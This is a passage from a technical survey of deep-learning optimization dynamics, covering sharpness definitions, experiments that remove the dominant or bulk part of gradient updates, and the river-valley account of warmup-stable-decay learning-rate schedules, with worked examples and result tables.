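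The objection is correct and seems to have no published reply. But Andreyev and Beneventano had already acknowledged the difference. They cited a 2023 finding by Sungyoon Lee and Cheongjae Jang that curvature along the gradient also settles at 2/η at the full-batch edge, so the two definitions should usually agree on whether a full-batch run has reached the edge.

Batch sharpness also has two definitions. Andreyev and Beneventano divide one average by another, whereas Andreyev and colleagues compute gᵀHg/‖g‖² for each batch and then average. The choice matters even with one parameter. Suppose the batches share a minimum and have curvature 50 or 150 with equal probability:

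| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch sharpness, average of the ratios | 100 |
| Smallest 2/η that is mean-square stable | 125 |
| Batch sharpness, ratio of the averages | 140 |

At η = 0.015, 2/η is about 133. The ratio of averages is above this, yet the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 19% per step. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that SGD on a quadratic is unstable when their batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, so the theorem must need further conditions. The average of ratios has the opposite problem, since it is still below the threshold when 2/η is 110, but training diverges.

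Cai and colleagues instead define the edge by mean-square stability. They replace each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation at a checkpoint and remove the directions in which the average curvature is zero or negative, since negative curvature makes a quadratic diverge at any learning rate. Training is at the edge if its learning rate is close to the largest one that is mean-square stable in the remaining directions. With full batches, that rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, as in the original definition.

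To estimate it, they simulated SGD on the quadratics at several learning rates and found where the parameters started to diverge. They devised the test mainly for language-model pretraining, but also applied it to a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. For most checkpoints in the middle of training, the simulated runs began to diverge at about the learning rate in use. The test requires a separate simulation for every learning rate tried, whereas batch sharpness needs only a gradient and one Hessian-vector product per sampled batch.

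## Removing the steep or the flat part of each update

Mini-batch noise and the oscillation at the edge of stability both keep the parameters moving back and forth along the steepest directions. To find out how much this movement contributes to training, researchers have split each update into a steep part and a flat part and removed one of them. The experiment grew out of the finding that most of the gradient lies in the steep part, which seemed to suggest that this part matters more.

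### Ten directions out of 90,000

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers with SGD and measured the full-batch gradient during training. For a problem with k classes, they took the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The span of these eigenvectors is now usually called the dominant subspace, and its orthogonal complement the bulk subspace. Early in training, the share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant subspace rose from a small value to nearly 1. This happened in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and in a fully connected network on MNIST, where the dominant subspace has ten dimensions out of about 90,000.

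In other settings they used a proxy that needs less compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the product Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, including in runs with random labels and with Adam, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size. They estimated that the cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector inside the dominant subspace and close to zero for one in the whole parameter space.

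The dominant subspace also changed slowly. The span of the top ten eigenvectors after about a hundred steps still overlapped substantially with their span much later in training, but the same was not true of the next ten.

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen almost entirely in the dominant subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so if 95% of the gradient's squared length lies in that subspace, a step that keeps only this part should achieve 95% of the decrease. They had not trained a network with such steps, and they warned that doing so might alter the Hessian or make the subspace start to move.

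### Training with one part removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing test on three small networks, with squared-error loss and batches of 50:

| Network | Training data | Dominant directions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer tanh network, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three-layer convolutional network, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
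| Two-layer Transformer, width 64 | 1,000 examples from SST2 (film-review sentiment) | 2 | 0.001 |

If u₁, …, u_k are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the dominant part of a mini-batch gradient g is

Pg = (u₁·g)u₁ + … + (u_k·g)u_k

A dominant-only run updates the parameters by −ηPg, and a bulk-only run by −η(g − Pg). Song and colleagues trained each network with ordinary SGD until a running average of ‖P∇L‖/‖∇L‖ passed 0.95, then switched to one of these updates. They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step.

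After the switch, the dominant-only runs stopped lowering the loss and eventually raised it slightly. The bulk-only runs lowered it about as fast as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each update. At the switch, training accuracy was only 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the Transformer, so both still had much room to improve.

Dominant-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss, in a VGG-11 and a ResNet-8, and with momentum and Adam. Song and colleagues tried bulk-only training in fewer settings, so the evidence that training can work without the steep part is narrower than the evidence that the steep part alone is not enough.

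Because the Hessian changes during training, a bulk-only run does not stay inside one fixed subspace. The projection may remove a direction at one step and keep it a few hundred steps later, once the eigenvectors have rotated. The experiment shows which part of each step matters, but the network could still eventually move far along directions that were once steep.

The projection also affects the Hessian. In the MNIST network, sharpness fell during dominant-only training and rose faster than usual during bulk-only training. The two runs soon reached regions with different curvature, so we can't treat them as the two components of an ordinary run.

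### How a gradient can point across the valley

Song and colleagues reproduce the result with a quadratic that is steep in x and flat in y:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss L is the average of the losses on two training examples, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. SGD picks one of the examples at random at each step and uses a learning rate of η = 0.0001.

At the point (0.01, 0.5), the full-batch gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley. A full-batch step from there lowers the loss by 0.0095 through x and by only 0.000025 through y. But an SGD step also pushes x by 0.005 to one side or the other, which adds 0.0125 to the loss on average. This more than cancels the gain from x, while the small gain from y accumulates from step to step.

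The table gives the average loss after 10,000 steps from that point.

| Run | Loss from x | Loss from y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Ordinary SGD | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Dominant-only SGD | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| Bulk-only SGD | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Every run that can move along y makes the same progress in that direction. The dominant-only run makes no progress along y, even though its updates initially keep 99.9% of the gradient's length.

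The first-order argument fails because it ignores how much noise in a steep direction raises the loss. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives, for a quadratic loss, the exact range of step sizes at which a projected step lowers the expected loss. In the example, at (0.01, 0.5), a dominant-only step lowers it only if η is below about 0.00008, while a bulk-only step lowers it for η up to 0.4. The learning rate in use, 0.0001, is slightly too large for the dominant-only step and far below the limit for the bulk-only step.

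Bulk-only SGD ends with a higher loss than ordinary SGD in this example because x stays where it was at the switch. In the real networks, bulk-only SGD did about as well as ordinary SGD, which suggests that the displacement across the valley added little to their loss. The gradient across the valley can still be large, because a displacement that produces a gradient of size G along a direction with curvature λ adds only G²/(2λ) to the loss, which is small when λ is large enough.

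### Noise and oscillation both produce the alignment

If noise pushes the parameters up the valley walls, removing it should turn the gradient toward the bulk. Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000. The share of the gradient in the dominant subspace fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 almost at once, while the loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly. Switching from full-batch to mini-batch steps restored the alignment as abruptly. Smaller batches and more artificial noise both increased the alignment.

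These runs used learning rates low enough to stay below the edge of stability. At the edge, the self-stabilizing oscillation replaces noise as the cause of the high dominant share. With full-batch steps and η = 0.1, the dominant share rose sharply to nearly 1 when sharpness reached the threshold of 20. Dominant-only training again stalled, while bulk-only training again matched the ordinary run. Song and colleagues found the same with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes the gradient a short distance uphill from the current weights to find flatter solutions.

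Momentum and Adam shift the balance toward the bulk without any projection. To measure this, Song and colleagues computed the learning rate that plain gradient descent would need to make the same movement against each part of the gradient. In full-batch training of the Transformer, averaged over the first 1,000 steps, the rates were as follows:

| Optimizer | Nominal rate | Effective rate, dominant | Effective rate, bulk |
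|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum of 0.9 cancels alternating pushes and builds up steady ones to ten times their size. In all three networks, optimizers with a higher effective rate in the bulk trained faster. This fits the valley picture, but the four optimizers compared also differ in other ways.

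### What happens without the steep part

If the steep part of each update only carries noise and oscillation, it should be possible to drop it and raise the learning rate. Zakarin and Singh (2025) tried this in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. In their first experiment, they used bulk-only updates from the start of training and recomputed the eigenvectors every ten steps. The table shows test accuracy (%) for a fully connected ReLU network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the Hessian estimated from 5,000 images.

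| Learning rate | Ordinary SGD | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 0.05 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35.9 |
| 0.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 32.5 |

Removing ten directions lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing twenty lowered it more, especially at the highest learning rate. The results were also erratic. When the Hessian was estimated from 500 images instead, removing ten directions at a learning rate of 0.1 gave an accuracy of only 29.7%.

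At larger learning rates, the loss in bulk-only runs often spiked or diverged, across architectures, activation functions and both common loss functions. Zakarin and Singh traced this to sharpness, which kept rising where it would have levelled off under ordinary SGD. A plausible reason is that bulk-only updates remove the oscillation that drives self-stabilization.

High sharpness alone need not ruin a bulk-only run, because the updates don't move along the steepest directions. Song and colleagues saw sharpness climb past 2/η in such a run while the loss kept falling. But when Zakarin and Singh removed the top twenty directions from each update on MNIST, curvature rose throughout the part of the spectrum they tracked, including the 21st eigenvalue. Once the largest eigenvalue outside the removed directions passes 2/η, the remaining updates can overshoot too.

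They also switched to bulk-only training after 6,000 ordinary steps and raised the learning rate at the same time. At first the loss fell faster than under SGD at the same learning rate, but then it became unstable. So the steep part of each update does little to lower the loss directly, but it keeps the curvature low enough for large steps.

The steep part of the update also helps at the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched an MNIST network to dominant-only updates at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only training was slower during this period. The network has presumably not yet reached the valley floor at this stage, so moving down the walls still lowers the loss.

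In a final experiment, on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they kept both parts but gave each its own learning rate. Larger bulk steps gave lower training loss. The best test accuracies came from settings that favoured the dominant part, though some that favoured the bulk also did well. In a preliminary run on the full MNIST dataset, Song and colleagues found that bulk-only training did as well as SGD on test data.

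### Other small subspaces, and another "bulk"

Training can succeed in a small subspace if the subspace is well chosen. Song and colleagues cite Tao Li and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 in just 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions were the directions along which the parameters had moved most during an earlier run. In the quadratic example, this method would pick a direction close to y, whereas the top Hessian eigenvector is x.

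Belrose and Scherlis (2024) report a result that seems opposite to Song and colleagues', but they use "the bulk" for a different subspace. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, they found that training restricted to their bulk fails, while training restricted to its complement works about as well as normal. They differentiate the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, which gives a matrix called the training Jacobian. Their bulk consists of the directions in which this matrix has singular values very close to 1, meaning that a small nudge to the initial parameters survives training almost unchanged.

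Their main network, a small classifier of handwritten digits, has 4,810 parameters, and about 3,000 of the singular values are close to 1. Removing ten dominant Hessian directions from the same network would leave a larger bulk of 4,800 dimensions, which must include many directions in which the parameters do change.

The quadratic example shows how the two definitions differ. Under gradient flow for a time t, a direction with curvature λ has a singular value of e^(−λt). After 20,000 steps at η = 0.0001, t is 2, and the singular value for y is about 0.14. So y is in the bulk as Song and colleagues define it, but not as Belrose and Scherlis do. Training within Belrose and Scherlis's bulk fails because changes along those directions have almost no effect on the network's output for data like the training set.

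### Several workers at once

In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) repeated the projection test with Local SGD, a distributed method in which several workers start from the same parameters, train separately for a few steps and then average their results. Dimlioglu and colleagues used four workers and five local steps, with networks similar to those of Song and colleagues and 5,000 training examples each. They left the local steps unchanged and projected only the averaged movement at the end of each round.

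The dominant-only runs stalled or diverged, and the bulk-only runs matched ordinary Local SGD or did slightly better. The workers still took full steps between averages, so this test is less restrictive than removing the steep part from every step.

The workers also offer a cheap way to find the steep directions. Between averages, gradient noise drives them apart. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ and noise variance σ², the variance of their disagreement after τ steps is proportional to

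σ² [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(τ−1))]

When ηλ is below 1, higher curvature makes the bracket smaller because it pulls the workers back toward each other. The disagreement is still largest in steep directions, but only because the noise there is much stronger. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that σ² grows at least in proportion to λ. If σ² is proportional to λ, then with η = 0.05 and five steps, a direction with curvature 10 would have about 27 times the disagreement variance of one with curvature 0.1.

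In experiments, the span of recent disagreements captured a substantial part of the gradient's dominant component, and storing more disagreements captured more of it. The method needed no Hessian computations, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it stored 12 to 48 vectors to approximate a subspace of only ten dimensions.

### Scaling the two parts separately

Instead of removing either part, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, shrink one and enlarge the other. Their method, the Bulk-Space-Filtration-Accelerator, replaces an optimizer's update v with

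αPv + γ(v − Pv)

The first experiment varied the two factors in a two-million-parameter Transformer trained on SST2. Changing α alone, the factor for the dominant part, had little effect on training speed, but larger values caused more and bigger loss spikes. Raising only γ, the other factor, to 3 made training much faster. Raising both to 3, which amounts to tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

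With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 reached in 50 epochs (passes through the data) the test accuracy that tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. This fourfold reduction in epochs doesn't account for computing Hessian eigenvectors, which takes a lot of computation. For larger models, Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the dominant subspace from the directions in which recent updates vary most, since the updates keep reversing along steep directions. On one GPU, this cut the time per estimate from 10.28 to 0.12 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also make a separate estimate for each block of parameters, such as one weight matrix.

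They tested this version on a vision Transformer and on language models with 72 and 134 million parameters, building it on Adam-mini, a variant of Adam that uses less memory. In each case it matched tuned AdamW, a standard form of Adam, in about half as many steps. For the 72-million-parameter model, the costs were:

| Method | Steps | Validation loss | Time | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
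| AdamW | 100,000 | 2.54 | 10.7 hours | 10.2 GB |
| AdamW, larger micro-batches | 100,000 | 2.54 | 9.3 hours | 17.6 GB |
| BSFA | 50,000 | 2.49 | 5.9 hours | 18.2 GB |

At similar memory use, BSFA was about 1.6 times as fast and reached a slightly lower loss. Storing its extra data in 4-bit form reduced memory use to 11.5 GB and gave a loss of 2.54.

This is the most practical evidence that enlarging the flat part of an update speeds up training, but it doesn't test the Hessian split directly. Zhou and colleagues compared their estimated directions with true Hessian eigenvectors only in the small SST2 Transformer, where the two agreed closely. In the language models, the method damps the directions that vary most within each block, and no one checked how many of these are among the steepest for the whole network. It's also unclear how many directions to treat as dominant, because the "classes"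 of a language model are the tens of thousands of tokens it can predict. The formal river model avoids this choice by defining the valley floor using the gradient and the flattest direction of the Hessian.

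## A river-valley model of language-model pretraining

The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule gives language models an odd loss curve. While the learning rate is constant, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. Once the learning rate starts to drop, the loss falls sharply, often below the cosine run's final loss. The constant phase leads to a better model, even though it looks like a poor use of compute judging by the loss alone.

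Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the pretraining loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly downstream but also makes them bounce between the hillsides, which adds to the loss and hides their progress. When the learning rate drops, the parameters settle toward the river and their progress shows in the loss. Xing and colleagues had already described SGD as bouncing above a valley floor. Wen and colleagues formalized the picture with definitions and theorems that split the loss into a river part and a hillside part.

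### A valley with two parameters

Take the loss

L = 5x² − 0.01y

The position x across the valley has curvature γ = 10, so gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 0.2. The position y along the river has a constant slope and no curvature. Suppose mini-batch noise adds a random error with variance σ² = 1 to the gradient in x and none to the gradient in y. The updates are then

x(t+1) = (1 − 10η) x(t) + η × noise

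y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.01η

Movement along the river lowers the loss by 0.0001η per step. Across the valley, each step shrinks x but also adds new noise, and the average of x² settles where the two effects balance:

average x² = (1 − ηγ)² × average x² + η²σ²

Solving for the average and multiplying by γ/2 gives the hillside loss:

ησ² / (2(2 − ηγ))

The table compares two runs that start at x = y = 0.

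| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| River progress after 1,000 steps | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Hillside loss | 0.050 | 0.0026 |
| Average loss after 1,000 steps | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
| Average loss after 50 more steps at η = 0.01 | −0.0074 | 0.0016 |

After 1,000 steps, the fast run has moved ten times as far along the river, but its loss is higher. Fifty steps at the lower rate remove almost all of its extra hillside loss and bring its loss well below the slow run's. The slow run would need about 10,000 steps to reach the same point. If both runs kept their original rates, the fast run's loss would not fall below the slow run's until about step 5,300.

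River progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over the run. A cosine schedule that ends at zero averages half its peak rate, while WSD with a linear decay over the last 10% of steps averages 95%. With a peak rate of 0.1 for both, river progress over 1,000 steps would therefore be 0.005 with cosine and 0.0095 with WSD.

### Defining the river

Wen and colleagues define a river as a curve on which the gradient always lies along the Hessian's flattest eigenvector, the one with the smallest eigenvalue. The loss on a river therefore has no slope toward either hillside. In the example, the flattest eigenvector points along y, and the gradient lies along y only where x = 0, so the river is the line x = 0.

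The river-valley model adds two main assumptions about the region around the river. The first is an eigengap, meaning that the flattest direction has much less curvature than any other. Its curvature is at most γ_flat in magnitude, while every other direction curves upward by more than γ + 4γ_flat, where γ is a positive constant.

The second assumption is that the river turns slowly. The flattest eigenvector may turn by at most κ/2 radians over a distance of Δ/γ, where Δ is the largest gradient norm in the region. The constant κ must be below 0.01, so the turn is less than a third of a degree.

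Under these assumptions, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a nearby point first descends to within 2κΔ/γ of the river. It then follows the river at the pace of a flow confined to it, with a relative error of at most 30κ. Gradient descent that starts on the river stays within 10κΔ/γ of it and, after k steps, has gone about as far as the confined flow would in time ηk. Doubling the learning rate η therefore roughly doubles the progress per step.

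Wen and colleagues prove that noise in SGD adds a hillside loss proportional to η, but the factor in their theorem seems too large. The theorem gives ησ²/2 per hillside direction, even in the version published in 2025, while the formula in the example and a lemma in the paper's appendix both give about ησ²/4 for small η. Their explanation of WSD depends only on this loss being proportional to η.

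The same lemma gives the fastest way to remove the hillside loss on a quadratic. The learning rate first drops to half its value, and then 1/η grows by γ at every step. Throughout the decay, the hillside loss is exactly ησ²/2, where η is the current learning rate. In the example, it falls from 0.05 to 0.005 in nine steps. A real network has many curvatures, so no single schedule is optimal for all of them. Gentle hillsides take longest to settle because their pull back toward the river is weaker.

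### Why text might produce steep and flat directions

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable the next token is. After "I am", many words are possible, and the model has to learn the right probability for each. Large steps keep overshooting these probabilities. When a fact determines the next token, the model only has to become more confident, and large steps speed this up.

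To make this precise, they invented a language of cities and names. Each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model has a separate parameter for every pair of city and name. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the names in a city, the curvatures of that city's loss add up to

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

At the minimum of the loss, these probabilities match the true ones. A city where 90% of residents share one name and 10% share another has a total curvature of 0.18, while a city with three names at 30%, 40% and 30% has 0.66. The loss is therefore steeper for cities where names are harder to predict.

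The curvature depends on the model's predictions rather than on the data. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over ten names has a total curvature of 0.9 for every city. So in this language the difference between river and hillside appears only as the model learns which cities are predictable.

This small model reproduced the WSD loss curve with 1,800 cities of each kind. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters on sentences that named a city and a resident, using either a constant or a decaying learning rate. Decay helped more on cities whose residents' names were less predictable, with a rank correlation of 0.388 between the improvement and the entropy of the names. On cities with predictable residents' names, the run with decay had a slightly higher loss than the constant run, even though its overall loss was lower.

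Both results go in the predicted direction, but the rank correlation of 0.388 is moderate, which means that entropy accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking. The experiment also did not measure whether unpredictable tokens create the steep Hessian directions of a model trained on ordinary text.

### Looking for the valley between checkpoints

To look for a valley in a real language model, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They saved the parameters after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then computed the loss along the straight line between the two checkpoints. The loss dipped between them, as expected if the checkpoints sit at different places on the hillsides. In a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, they decayed the learning rate over 5 billion tokens. The loss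 fell smoothly along the line from the start of that decay to its end. Both patterns held for other starting points and durations.

The model also roughly predicts the depth of the dip. If two checkpoints have independent positions across a quadratic valley, the midpoint between them has half their average hillside loss. In the GPT-2 run, the dip was a few hundredths and the loss fell by about a tenth during decay, which is close to the predicted ratio.

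An ordinary round bowl would produce the same measurements, so they don't establish that the loss has a river. Suppose the loss is 5(x² + y²), with noise in both directions. A constant learning rate leaves the parameters at random places around the centre, so the loss dips along the line between two checkpoints, and lowering the rate brings the parameters smoothly toward the centre. But this loss rises in every direction from the centre, so there is no direction in which training could keep making progress.

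A two-dimensional map that Wen and colleagues made is more informative. They took two checkpoints from a constant-rate run and decayed the learning rate from each. They used the line between the two decayed models as the river direction, and the line from a decayed model back to its undecayed checkpoint as the hillside direction. The loss was much flatter along the river direction. However, each axis of the map is scaled to the length of its own segment, so the difference in steepness partly depends on the segments' lengths. The map also covers only one plane in a space of 124 million dimensions.

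Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, tested whether these patterns are specific to language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model and a 334,000-parameter convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images. Both loss curves had the typical WSD shape, and the loss between checkpoints again dipped in the constant phase and fell smoothly during decay. However, the convolutional network needed a decay of at least 35% of the run to match a cosine schedule, compared with the 20% they used for the language model.

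This behaviour therefore can't come only from the unpredictability of text, since an image of an aeroplane has one correct label. But Belloni and colleagues stopped training before the convolutional network fitted its data perfectly, so its predictions for some images would still have been uncertain.

They also compared the curvature (from the Hessian) along the main direction of movement just before and just after decay began. In both networks, the direction just after decay began had more curvature, which fits a change from moving along the river to moving down a hillside.

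A second set of loss maps is harder to reconcile with this picture. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov and colleagues mapped the loss of a 210-million-parameter language model in the decay phase, or cooldown. One axis ran from the model before cooldown to the model after it, and the other followed ten optimizer steps. At the start of cooldown, they saw a valley along the first axis and took it as strong support for the river-valley model. But in Wen and colleagues' account, almost the same direction is the hillside rather than the river.

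Both descriptions can be right if the network has a wide range of curvatures. The cooldown direction may be steep compared with the direction of long-term movement downstream, but gentle compared with the directions in which single steps bounce. In that case, the network has no sharp division between river and hillside, and whether a direction counts as one or the other depends on which directions we compare it with.

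### The shape of the decay

Dremov and colleagues also investigated why some cooldown shapes work better than others. For each shape, they started nine runs from the same checkpoint, each with the same data in a different order, and then averaged the nine sets of parameters. They defined the variance as the gap between the runs' average loss and the loss of the averaged model. They defined the bias as the gap between the averaged model and a better reference model, which they got from longer cooldowns.

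In the river picture, averaging models cancels their random positions on the hillsides but keeps their progress downstream. Variance corresponds to hillside loss, and bias to how far downstream the averaged model still has to travel. As expected, schedule shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias and higher variance.

The best shapes balanced the two. One of them cut the learning rate immediately to 70% of its value, then lowered it linearly to zero. The optimal schedule for a quadratic also starts with a sudden drop, but a larger one, to 50%. Another shape, based on a square root, did almost as well, so the exact curve doesn't seem to matter much.

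Optimizer settings mattered about as much as the shape. AdamW keeps moving averages of the gradient and of its square, and a setting called β₂ controls how far back the second average reaches. Extending that average over more steps during cooldown generally improved the result, up to a point. A simple valley model with plain SGD can't account for this, because plain SGD keeps no such average.

Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns on different data and averaged the resulting models. The averaged model was better than the individual ones, but a single longer run on all the same data was better still. The river picture predicts this, since averaging removes hillside loss without moving the model further downstream.

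### Batch size and hillside loss

If gradient noise causes the hillside loss, a larger batch should reduce it just as a lower learning rate does. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so for small η the hillside loss is proportional to η/B. River progress per token is also proportional to η/B, because a larger batch means fewer steps for the same amount of data. Either multiplying B by 16 or dividing η by 16 should therefore give a similar curve of loss against tokens.

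Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, ran this comparison with small LLaMA-type language models. The two changes gave very similar validation losses regardless of when in the run they were made. Combining a fourfold larger batch with a fourfold lower learning rate also gave very similar losses. Cutting the learning rate by four without changing the batch gave a clearly different curve.

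This is good evidence that noise causes much of the loss that disappears during decay. It is weaker evidence that the loss landscape contains a river, since Zhou and colleagues derive the same prediction from a theory in which noise determines whether training ends up in a deep basin or a wide one.

### WSD-S: continuing from the decayed model

Researchers often want finished models at several training lengths from one run. With ordinary WSD, they decay the learning rate to get a finished model, then resume training from the checkpoint saved before the decay. This discards the progress made during the decay. The theory of Wen and colleagues implies that the parameters still move downstream while the learning rate is falling, so they proposed continuing from the decayed model instead. They call this variant WSD-S, for "simplified".

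The WSD-S experiments used language models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Each WSD-S run produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. Their losses were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs planned for each length. The three cosine runs needed 350 billion tokens in total, compared with 200 billion for WSD-S.

WSD-S also did slightly better than ordinary WSD for the same total compute, except in one comparison with the smallest model. Reusing the decay saves only a little compute. To produce models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps with 10% decays, ordinary WSD takes 53,750 steps in total, while WSD-S takes 50,000.

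The gain over repeated cosine cycles looked much larger. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, WSD-S had a loss 0.04 lower after two cycles of 50 billion tokens each. But the learning rate was the same for both schedules, and a sweep on another dataset, DCLM, suggests that this choice matters a great deal:

| Peak learning rate | Final loss, repeated cosine | Final loss, WSD-S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.547 | 2.527 |
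| 0.001 | 2.519 | 2.509 |
| 0.002 | 2.497 | 2.496 |
| 0.004 | 2.501 | 2.511 |

When each schedule uses its best learning rate, the gap shrinks to 0.001. This fits the river model, in which a cosine schedule can make up for its lower average rate with a higher peak. Much of the gap at low rates may therefore come from a peak that was too low for the cosine schedule.

Wen and colleagues also swapped the schedules halfway through training. Models that had used WSD-S for the first 50 billion tokens consistently did better in the second half than models that had used cosine, whichever schedule came next. The researchers suggest that a long time at low learning rates harms a model's ability to keep learning.

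The river model may provide a simpler explanation. The short WSD decay gives the model less time to settle down gentle hillsides, so at the halfway point a WSD model with the same total loss as a cosine model could have more hillside loss but be further downstream. That lead would then show up in the loss after further training. Nobody has measured the hillside and river parts of the loss separately to check this.

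Decays lasting 8% to 12% of the run gave almost the same final loss, but starting the decay right after a loss spike raised the final loss by about 0.02 in one run. A more general drawback of WSD, according to *Through the River* (2025), is that the loss in the constant phase doesn't show how good the model would be after decay. This is one reason researchers are interested in methods that need no decay phase.

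### Where the theory stops short

The theorem for gradient descent requires a learning rate below γ/(2γ_max²), where γ is the curvature of the gentlest hillside and γ_max is the largest curvature near the river. If these are 1 and 100, the theorem covers only rates below 0.00005, whereas gradient descent on a quadratic with the same largest curvature is stable up to 0.02, a rate 400 times larger. Wen and colleagues suspected that a better proof could raise the theorem's limit.

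In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) raised it to almost 2/γ_max. But their proof requires γ/γ_max to be between κ^(1/32) and 1/200, which is possible only if κ is below about 10⁻⁷³. It also requires the river's curvature to be at most √κ times γ_max. Under these conditions, the river is practically straight and its slope is practically constant. Lu and colleagues say that they chose these constants for the proof and did not optimize them, so the true conditions may be much milder.

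Even the improved limit excludes the edge of stability, where the parameters oscillate because of instability. In Wen and colleagues' SGD theorem, the parameters bounce only because of noise. The central flow splits the loss in a similar way for oscillations at the edge of stability.

Close to the threshold, hillside loss is no longer proportional to the learning rate. In the two-parameter example, η = 0.19 gives a hillside loss of 0.95, twenty times the small-η estimate of ησ²/4. Lowering η to 0.15 would remove more than 80% of it. In Dremov and colleagues' cooldowns, perplexity, a standard measure of language-model error that rises with the loss, closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve, with no such sudden fall. This suggests that most of the hillside loss in their model came from directions well below the threshold.

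The SGD theorem also assumes that the river is straight, that noise acts only across it and is equally strong in every hillside direction, and that the curvature hardly changes. Wen and colleagues saw the same trade-off between speed and bouncing when they ran SGD on a two-parameter loss with a winding river, so a straight river may not be essential. The assumption of nearly constant curvature is harder to defend, because Belloni and colleagues found that sharpness rose during the decay phase in both of their networks, as it did when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate in full-batch experiments.

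The eigengap is probably the least realistic assumption. It allows only one flat direction and requires all the others to curve upward, whereas real networks have a vast number of nearly flat directions, some of which curve downward. Wen and colleagues propose a generalized river with several dimensions, in which the gradient lies in the span of the flattest eigenvectors. They prove that such a river exists in their toy language, under extra conditions, but they have not extended the theorems about training to it. Using a river with several dimensions also means deciding, once again, how many directions to count as flat.

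It may be possible to explain the WSD loss curve without a river valley. Fabian Schaipp and colleagues showed in 2025 that the curve closely resembles an upper bound from convex optimization theory, which doesn't assume a valley. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) offers both the river-valley and the convex explanation for its own WSD curves. A neural network's loss is not convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that it behaved somewhat like a convex function along the path of training. At nearly every point they sampled, a small step against the gradient would have brought the parameters closer to their final values.

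The two explanations are compatible because the two-parameter valley is convex. The convex bound explains the shape of the loss curve, while the river model also includes claims about the directions in which the parameters move. The best evidence for those claims is the projection experiments on small networks, in which training continued without the steep part of each update. Researchers have since designed several optimizers around the same idea, and *AMUSE* (2026) describes them as either enlarging movement along the river or damping oscillation across the valley.

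In the two-parameter example, the hillsides are equally steep everywhere along the river. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a more general loss, c(y) + ½a(y)x², in which the curvature a(y) can change as the parameters move downstream.

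## Narrowing valleys, averaging and momentum

In the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x², c(y) is the height of the river, which falls as y moves downstream, and a(y) is the curvature across the valley. If a(y) rises downstream, the valley narrows and sharpness increases as training follows the river, so the river-valley picture includes progressive sharpening.

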